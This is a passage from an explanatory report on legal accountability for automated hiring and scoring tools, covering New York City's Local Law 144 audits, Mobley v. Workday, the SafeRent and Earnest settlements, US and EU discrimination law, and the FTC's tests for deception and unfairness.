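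In November 2026, Keita and colleagues asked a different question and found a gap in the opposite direction. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés and wrote 12 versions of each, covering every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. Average estimates were higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Gaps between racial groups were less consistent.

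The male and female versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a further test on 300 résumés, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight cases. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. An employer that hid only names would therefore leave much of this difference in place. Together, the two studies suggest that an auditor should test the decision the employer delegates to the model, because a model that favours women for interviews might still suggest lower pay for them.

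Both studies tested models alone, without an employer's cut-off, other software or recruiters. The pymetrics records are much closer to real decisions because they contain real applicants and the recommendations that employers received, though not the final hiring decisions. They also show a gap that no test with changed names could have found, since the games contained no names. The supermarket's formula would also pass such a test, because it gives Emily and Ryan identical scores if their work histories are identical, but it still selects women at 60% of the rate for men.

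## New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to make employers commission and publish figures for commercial hiring software, such as interview rates for men and women, which employers can normally keep private. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) contains the details. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

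### What an employer has to do

The employer first works out whether the law covers its software. The law applies to tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in screening people for a job or promotion. Under the department's rule, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The supermarket's software would qualify because its recruiters interview only people with high scores. A rival chain that used the same software but gave equal weight to the score and the recruiter's reading of the CV would not need an audit.

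The employer needs an auditor who did not help build, sell or use the tool and who has no job with, or financial stake in, the employer or the tool's vendor. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

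Few employers interview everyone who scores above the median, so the published ratio can hide a larger gap at the cut-off they use. Holistic AI, an auditing company, warned in its comments on the draft rule, which the department published in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, that the measure can also be misleading when scores fall into two clusters.

The auditor must normally use records from actual use of the tool, which can come from several employers. An employer may rely on pooled records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined "statistically significant". Auditors may not estimate anyone's race or sex from a name or address. They exclude people whose race or sex is unknown from the calculations and report how many they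 excluded.

Auditors may also omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report its size and its selection or scoring rate. In the department's example, the only ratio below 0.8 belongs to such a group: 17 Native American women, seven of whom the tool selected. One more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, so the exemption has a statistical reason. But it repeatedly applies to the same small groups, even though an auditor could combine several years of records to learn more about them.

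The employer must post a summary of the audit and the date it began using the tool in the jobs section of its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses, at least ten business days in advance. NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, objected that this wait would slow hospital hiring. The final rule allows a general notice on the employer's website, so the employer has to wait only once, not for each opening. However, an applicant who goes straight to a job advertisement may never see the notice.

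The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The total could be higher if the city also counted each failure to notify an applicant as a violation.

### What the law does not require

Under Local Law 144, an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.4 can keep using the tool. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to a poor result. Other discrimination laws still apply, and rejected applicants can still sue. The department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights and itself enforces only the duties to audit, publish and notify.

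Employers must explain how to request a different selection process but need not offer one. The city does not approve auditors, and employers do not have to send it their audits. Vendors have no duty to have their products audited. The required calculations do not cover age or disability, or whether a high score predicts good work.

Supporters expected that publishing audit results would lead applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to choose fairer ones for fear of a discrimination case. But an impact ratio gives applicants little basis for avoiding a tool, because no law requires employers to publish the same figure for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

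### The first count, in late 2023

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audits and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City.

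These counts are probably somewhat low. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers also found two more audits when they sent follow-up emails to employers. The sample favoured companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little information about shops or warehouses.

Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with good results also had more reason to publish. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

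### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 116 audits they collected came from 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, some of them vendors. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, but not all such software scores people or falls under the law.

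In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386, because one audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and were spread randomly across audits with 23 ratios each, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

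Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which the other 9% used. Some of the test data could not show whether a tool discriminated against real applicants. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another test produced identical selection rates for every group.

Several audits that used real records lacked the race or sex of far more applicants than they included. Pooling records from different employers also made it hard to learn anything about a particular one. An employer that contributed 50 applications to a pool of 100,000 could post the pooled result as its own audit, even if it used a different cut-off score and hired for different jobs from the other employers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports posted by different employers, including JetBlue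 and Pfizer. The figures probably came from the same analysis of tools made by the vendor HireVue.

Many audits also had errors or gaps that a simple check could have caught. The city defines an impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the rate of the highest group, so it cannot exceed 1, but 54% of audits reported at least one ratio above 1. Employers must publish the date they began using the tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find it in 86% of audits. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tool and no longer needed an audit.

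### The State Comptroller's audit of the department

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

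Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Nobody has fully investigated the 17, and one company may account for several. Even so, the department had made little effort to find violations. DLA Piper notes that the department used neither its own enforcement workbook nor the technical experts available at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

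Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the department took its 32 companies from those lists. The review therefore could not find the most serious violation, which is using a covered tool and publishing nothing.

The department relied on complaints to find such companies, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools, so a count of recorded complaints would understate how many people had tried to complain.

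The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, had told the City Council much the same six months earlier, explaining that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The lack of resources is a fair defence, but the department had hardly looked for violations, so it cannot fairly cite a lack of evidence.

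The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it would not study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or commit to a full investigation of the 17 potential problems.

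### Changes in 2026

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In the autumn Levine set out a strategy for AI that, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, emphasises enforcing existing laws. Levine could also reverse the department's decision, made before he took over, not to look for violators. But the new staff must divide their time between hiring tools, personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

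The duties under Local Law 144 have not changed. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not amend the earlier law. In August 2026 the department's web page on Local Law 144, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invited online complaints but had no register of audits.

### Why so few audits appeared

The Cornell students found no audit for 253 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city. This doesn't show that those employers broke the law, because an outside investigator cannot tell whether the law covers them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. An employer with no visible audit may use no automated hiring tool, may use one that falls outside the law's definition, or may have posted its audit where nobody can find it. It may also use a covered tool without having an audit,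 or be hiding the audit it has.

The researchers found direct evidence that employers exempt themselves. Of the 26 that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Nobody checked these answers, and the employers that replied may not be typical. Some probably had no automated tool, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others that moved away from the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law.

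The narrow definition makes it easy for an employer to claim an exemption and hard for anyone else to dispute it, because outsiders cannot tell from an employer's website how much weight its recruiters give a score. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. No study has counted the employers that avoid the audit requirement because of the definition, so its effect on the number of audits is unknown.

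Applicants' inability to see the tools explains the lack of complaints better than it explains the lack of audits. The department asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which someone who received no notice is unlikely to know. Even the trained students had trouble recognising audits, and only 31% of the documents they recorded as possible audits were audits.

The Comptroller's review is strong evidence that enforcement was passive, but it does not show how many employers skipped an audit for that reason. They had a motive, because publishing a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while publishing nothing carried almost no risk of a fine. The auditors' accounts of hidden results suggest that some employers reasoned this way. The best-supported explanation is that employers used a narrow definition to exempt themselves, and the city checked so little that a false claim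 of exemption was unlikely to be discovered.

### Choices for other audit laws

A legislature can avoid this uncertainty by basing the audit requirement on what a tool does. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would require some audits of scores that recruiters barely look at. A cheaper option is to let employers claim an exemption by filing a short signed statement that names the tool and explains why the law doesn't cover it. Investigators could then check the claim, and a false statement could itself be an offence.

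The duty could also fall on vendors, who have the model and often many employers' records. But a vendor may not know each employer's cut-off score or which applicants the recruiters interviewed. It would make sense for the vendor to supply a technical audit of each version of the tool and the employer to add selection rates for its own applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in a standard, machine-readable format. They found employers replacing last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. A register that kept old versions would preserve the earlier audits. It could also automatically reject audits with a missing date or an impact ratio above 1.

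The figures should reflect the employer's actual decisions, so auditors should use its real cut-off and report its results separately from any pooled data, even when the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Gerchick and colleagues also want auditors to report the selection rate of people whose race or sex is unknown, which narrows the range of possible impact ratios without further reducing applicants' privacy.

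More informative audits would give employers more reason to hide them. A law could bar published audits from court, but rejected applicants would then lose some of their best evidence. Larger fines for failing to file would preserve that evidence if employers expected the failure to be noticed.

The Comptroller concluded that Local Law 144 allows the department to act without a complaint, although *Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate on its own initiative. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. The department could therefore draw 32 employers at random from those advertising jobs in the city and require each to disclose what software it uses and how. If eight were breaking the law, the rate among all such employers would probably be between about 11% and 43%. That range is wide, but it would be the first estimate of how many employers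 violate the law.

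## Proving discrimination in court

Rejected applicants can sue over a biased hiring tool under general discrimination laws, whether or not an audit law applies. Similar laws cover housing and credit. In the United States, these laws allow two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that appears neutral.

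### What each side must show

A disparate treatment claim requires proof of intent. Code that rejects older people based on their date of birth is among the most direct forms of such proof. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an EEOC case alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had uncovered the practice by reapplying with a more recent date of birth and getting an interview.

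A claimant without direct evidence usually begins by showing that they were qualified and that the employer rejected them and kept looking. The employer must then give a lawful reason, and the claimant must prove that it is a pretext. The supermarket chain could answer that its formula penalised career gaps equally for men and women. A disparate treatment claim would then fail unless someone had chosen the penalty to keep women out.

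A disparate impact claim requires no proof of motive. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, sets out three steps:

1. The claimant identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

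The rejected shop worker would identify the penalty for career gaps, point to the lower interview rate for women, and use a statistical test to rule out chance. The chain would then need evidence that a year out of work predicts poor performance in a shop. If it had that evidence, she could propose the formula without the penalty, which was almost as accurate. If nobody can separate the parts of a hiring process, Title VII lets the claimant treat the whole process as one practice, which helps when software combines dozens of inputs.

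| Federal law | Decisions covered | Protected traits | Disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Employment | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Written into the statute in 1991 |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Employment | Age 40 and over | Supreme Court accepted them for employees in 2005; courts disagree about job applicants |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Employment, among other areas | Disability | Statute covers job criteria that screen out disabled people |
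| Fair Housing Act | Renting, home sales and mortgages | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children | Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance | Supreme Court has not decided |

Employers have an easier defence under the age law. They need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a fairer alternative existed.

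### Suing the vendor: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection allegedly arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday denies his allegations, and no court has decided whether its software discriminates.

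Federal employment laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' agent, because they delegated the work of rejecting applicants to its software. At that stage of the case, she had to assume that his factual allegations were true. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, and she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

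An agent normally works under the control of whoever hired it, yet employers cannot see how Workday's software reaches its scores. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that an employer needs only the right to control its agent, even if it rarely uses that right. An employer can switch off a feature, override a result or end the contract. Chang also argues that the theory survives the EEOC's withdrawal of its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, because the word "agent" is in the statute. This textual argument is strong, but no appeals court has yet considered it in this case. The theory also does not cover vendors whose software merely applies criteria that the employer chose. Judge Lin compared such vendors to the maker of a spreadsheet program, who would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by age.

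In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 or over who, since 24 September 2020, applied through Workday's platform and "were denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected them automatically.

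Claimants needed only substantial allegations of a common policy to reach this stage, and the immediate effect was that their lawyers could notify possible members of the collective. Chang links the collective to 1.1 billion applications, but that figure is Workday's own count of rejected applications, not people, and it doesn't account for the limits in the collective's definition.

Workday argued that the age discrimination statute protects only existing employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. Judge Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, but the federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have accepted it (HR Dive, 2026). She later refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still throw out the age claim after years of work on the evidence.

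A ruling on 22 June 2026 let the claimants also rely on California's employment discrimination law in their case against Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this law can apply to applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, a vendor is liable for its own part in a decision, whether or not its customer is liable. Judge Lin also let one claimant argue that the software uses signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. She removed a new race claim and a theory about Workday's own hiring, which the claimants had added without permission. The California ruling concerns only what the claimants may try to prove, but it could matter well beyond this case if other vendors also run their tools from the state.

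More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that collective, which would leave each person to sue alone. It also asked her to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings and gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. Judge Lin will then examine the evidence more closely than she did in 2025.

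### Who was actually scored?

Workday's main argument against the collective is that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored them. Such evidence is hard to assemble because nobody has the whole record. An applicant knows where they applied and how old they are, but sees only a rejection. Workday knows which employers switched on the features. The employers know what their recruiters did and control the application data, though Workday stores it.

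The court's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) set out a way to link applicants to the software's recommendations. Applicants would list the employers they had applied to, and an independent administrator would check those employers against Workday's list of customers that had used the AI features. The lawyers would then ask the matching employers what the software had recommended for each person. The claimants must eventually prove that the software did not recommend them.

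The claimants had difficulty getting the employers' data. When Judge Lin certified the collective, she expected that Workday could probably get it, because its contracts allow access under a court order. A year later another judge, Laurel Beeler, held that this clause did not give Workday legal control of its customers' data, so the claimants could not make Workday produce it. Meanwhile, Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, some customers that had received subpoenas were telling the claimants to ask Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged everyone to work out the problem together.

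Workday now says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the claimants obtained contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Judge Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could be used to estimate age, but this is possible only if the claimants can get them.

Workday also points out that the claimants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had a challenged feature switched on and from nearly 500 that did not. This is good evidence that applicants cannot tell from a rejection whether software scored them, but it does little to show that the software had no effect, because people who join such a case have mostly been unsuccessful, whatever the overall rejection rate. To measure the software's effect, an expert would need ages, scores and outcomes for everyone who applied to the 112 employers, including those who got jobs.

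Workday's own bias tests might help settle the matter, but the claimants cannot see them. Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects the tests, because Workday's lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and that Workday had not given up this protection by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet. A few weeks later, Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the claimants cannot check this. Judge Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

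Maatman and colleagues, whose firm defends employers, advise companies to arrange bias testing through their lawyers so that it stays private. Compulsory audits are harder to keep private this way. One of Judge Beeler's reasons for letting Workday keep its data private was that the company had not submitted it to a regulator.

### How notices, reasons and records help

A notice naming the software, sent to each applicant with the result, would have largely established who was scored. An applicant who is also given a reason for refusal knows which practice to challenge. If the supermarket had told the rejected woman that her career gap lowered her score, she could have skipped much of the investigation.

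The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires American lenders that refuse an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Employers have no such general duty. In another California case, claimants are trying to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act against Eightfold AI. The Act gives people rights to see and correct reports that companies compile about them. The claimants allege, according to HR Dive, that Eightfold secretly compiled such reports on job applicants and ranked the applicants by "likelihood of success".

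Records matter most for proving a pattern. Federal rules generally require private employers to keep job applications for only one year, or longer if someone files a discrimination charge. An employer could have lawfully deleted an application from late 2020 before Mobley sued in 2023. Useful records would show the software version, score, cut-off, recruiter's action and final outcome for both successful and rejected applicants.

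### Two settlements: SafeRent and Earnest

In 2022 two Black women in Massachusetts who used government housing vouchers sued SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants for landlords. They alleged that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for vouchers paying much of the rent. In 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claims go ahead, even though SafeRent was not a landlord.

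SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and denied wrongdoing. It agreed that for five years it would not supply scores for voucher holders unless outside experts had validated them for that group. The judge approved the settlement in November 2024. No court decided whether the score discriminated, or whether it predicted who would pay the rent. Landlords can still refuse voucher holders based on the rest of SafeRent's report, although some states forbid refusing someone because they use a voucher.

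The Massachusetts attorney general brought a case against the student lender Earnest. One of Earnest's models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, had not tested its models for disparate impact and had given applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, test its models, adopt written controls and report to the attorney general.

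The settlement meant that nobody had to prove these allegations either. College default rates may well help predict whether someone repays a loan, and a trial would have examined whether that justified the model's unequal effect and whether a fairer model would have worked as well. The settlement came less than three months after a presidential order for the federal government to abandon disparate impact, and it shows that a state can still use it.

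### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declares it US policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directs federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC had supported Mobley in court in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but in September 2025 it decided to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the credit discrimination rules, proposed removing disparate impact from them.

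An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private claimants keep their rights under Title VII. They must still file a charge with the EEOC before suing, usually within 180 days, or 300 days where a state agency enforces a similar law. When the EEOC closes the charge, it sends a notice that lets the person sue. But claimants lose an investigator who can demand an employer's records before a lawsuit begins. Few rejected applicants can pay for the experts and years of litigation that the Workday case has required.

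The gap is wider for organisations that receive federal money, such as universities. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race discrimination by such organisations. The Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce those rules. With the rules gone, a student who says admissions software has an unjustified racial effect may have no federal claim unless someone intended that effect.

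The order's central argument is that employers who fear lawsuits over group differences will hire by race or sex to make their figures match, which is itself discrimination. Supporters add that groups may differ in qualifications for reasons the employer did not create, and that defending even a valid test is expensive. The Supreme Court recognised part of this problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that a city had broken Title VII by discarding promotion exam results because White candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones.

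Opponents reply that a difference between groups does not decide a case, because an employer can keep a practice the job requires. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established the disparate impact doctrine, a power company required a high school diploma and minimum test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well. The opponents' argument is stronger for software, because a formula can exclude a group without anyone intending it. The supermarket's penalty for career gaps would almost certainly be legal under a law that banned only intentional discrimination.

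The worry about quotas is most convincing when officials treat a figure such as the four-fifths rule as a target. It is less convincing when someone challenges a particular input that does not predict performance, because the employer can remove that input for every applicant without considering anyone's race or sex.

### State laws on automated decisions

Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court halted enforcement in April 2026. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the new law to apply to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

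Colorado's new AI law does not mention algorithmic discrimination, according to CFO Dive. It focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review of important decisions, such as those about jobs. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Colorado's older discrimination laws remain in force, and the new notices and records could supply evidence for claims under them.

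California has two relevant sets of rules. Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated tools. They also require employers to keep related records for four years and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to a claim. From January 2027, separate privacy regulations will require many businesses to tell people before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in important decisions. These regulations will also give people the right to an explanation and, with exceptions, the right to opt out. A business may argue that the privacy rules do not apply because its recruiters have too large a role in the decisions, as with New York City's law.

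Illinois has the most direct rule. Since January 2026, the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring or other employment decisions, and from using postcodes as a substitute for a protected trait. Employers must also tell workers and applicants that they use AI in these decisions. People can bring claims themselves after going to the state's human rights agency.

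Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the law bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, and calls it the strictest employer liability provision in any state. That description seems overstated, because federal law already prevents employers from escaping liability by delegating hiring, and a claimant in Connecticut must still prove discrimination.

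States also face federal resistance. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the FTC Act overrides them.

### The contrast with Europe

EU equality law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer shows that the rule is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. The employer must therefore address fairer alternatives in its own defence, whereas under Title VII the claimant must prove that a fairer alternative exists.

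A European claimant can shift the burden of proof by presenting facts that suggest discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court may count an employer's refusal to give any information as one of those facts. An employer that refuses to disclose anything about a secret scoring tool therefore risks having to prove that it did not discriminate.

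The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, adds rights that do not depend on discrimination. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. When an exception for contracts or consent allows such a decision, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Like the agency theory in Mobley's case, this ruling applies to the company that produced the score as well as the one that used it.

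A person can also demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice required an understandable explanation of how the company had used the person's data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. The rejected shop worker could use this right to learn that her career gap had lowered her score. She would still need other applicants' results to show that the rule disadvantaged women.

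## Enforcing consumer protection law against AI companies

Consumer protection law covers AI products that mislead or injure customers, even when they treat no group worse than another and so fall outside discrimination law. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It contains no special rules for AI, so the FTC applies the same tests for unfairness and deception to a chatbot as to any other product. A company breaks the law if its conduct meets either test.

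### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out the test for deception in a letter to Congress:

1. The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers it is likely to mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The claim or omission is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

To challenge an advertising claim as deceptive, the FTC does not have to find a customer who believed it. Suppose the pharmacy chain whose chatbot gave dangerous advice had advertised it as "Every answer checked against official drug information". A software update then cut the chatbot off from its drug database for five weeks, and it kept answering questions without that check.

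The advertisement's claim was false for five weeks. Because the claim is express, the FTC can take its meaning from the words, and customers would be reasonable to take it literally. The line at the bottom of the screen warning that AI can make mistakes may not protect the chain, because the FTC considers the overall impression and small print may not correct a false headline. Customers also would not learn from the warning that the promised check had stopped. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually treats claims about health or safety as material too.

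A slogan such as "Your friendliest pharmacist" would probably be lawful, because the FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. But the FTC rejected that defence for a television antenna that the seller called an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertising was grossly exaggerated too. A claim that a chatbot is "safe" is harder to classify, because the company might call it an opinion while a parent might think it means someone had tested the chatbot with children. If a company aims a product at children, the FTC asks how a reasonable child would understand the claim.

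### The test for unfairness

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice can be unfair even if the company made no claims about its product. Suppose the pharmacy chain had never advertised its chatbot, and the FTC challenged the practice of letting it answer questions about medicines without the database.

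At the 0.6% failure rate from the earlier test, customers would get nearly 300 dangerous answers in five weeks. Most of those customers might come to no harm, but a few could become seriously ill. The chain would argue that customers could have asked a pharmacist instead, but they had no reason to if the answer looked reliable.

Whether the harm outweighs the benefits depends on how the FTC defines the practice. The chain would define it as offering quick, free advice, which helped tens of thousands of people during those weeks. The FTC would define it as running the chatbot without its database, which helped hardly anyone, since the chain could have reconnected the database or switched the chatbot off. The narrower definition is fairer here because the FTC is not objecting to the rest of the service.

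Deception is usually easier to prove, because the agency can compare an advertisement with the facts and doesn't have to weigh harms against benefits. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency's earlier AI work mostly concerned claims about what products could do. In 2024, for example, the commissioners voted 5–0 to bring a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2024), the company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service could replace a professional.

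### From a complaint to an order

A customer's complaint, a press report or a company's own disclosure can start an investigation. The public seldom hears of it at this stage, because FTC investigations are generally confidential. Antitrust magazine (2017) reports that most companies learn they are under investigation when they receive a civil investigative demand or a letter asking for information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the commissioners must first pass a resolution allowing compulsory demands. A demand can require documents, written answers and testimony. News reports often call these demands subpoenas, which have much the same effect. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and a company that defies the court risks penalties for contempt.

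Investigators need records of what the company promised, what it knew and what the system did.

| Record | What it can show | Example from the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, app-store descriptions and sales presentations | What the company claimed, when and to whom | The promise to check every answer, and the dates it appeared |
| Test results | What the company knew about failures | A test with 12 dangerous answers in 2,000 |
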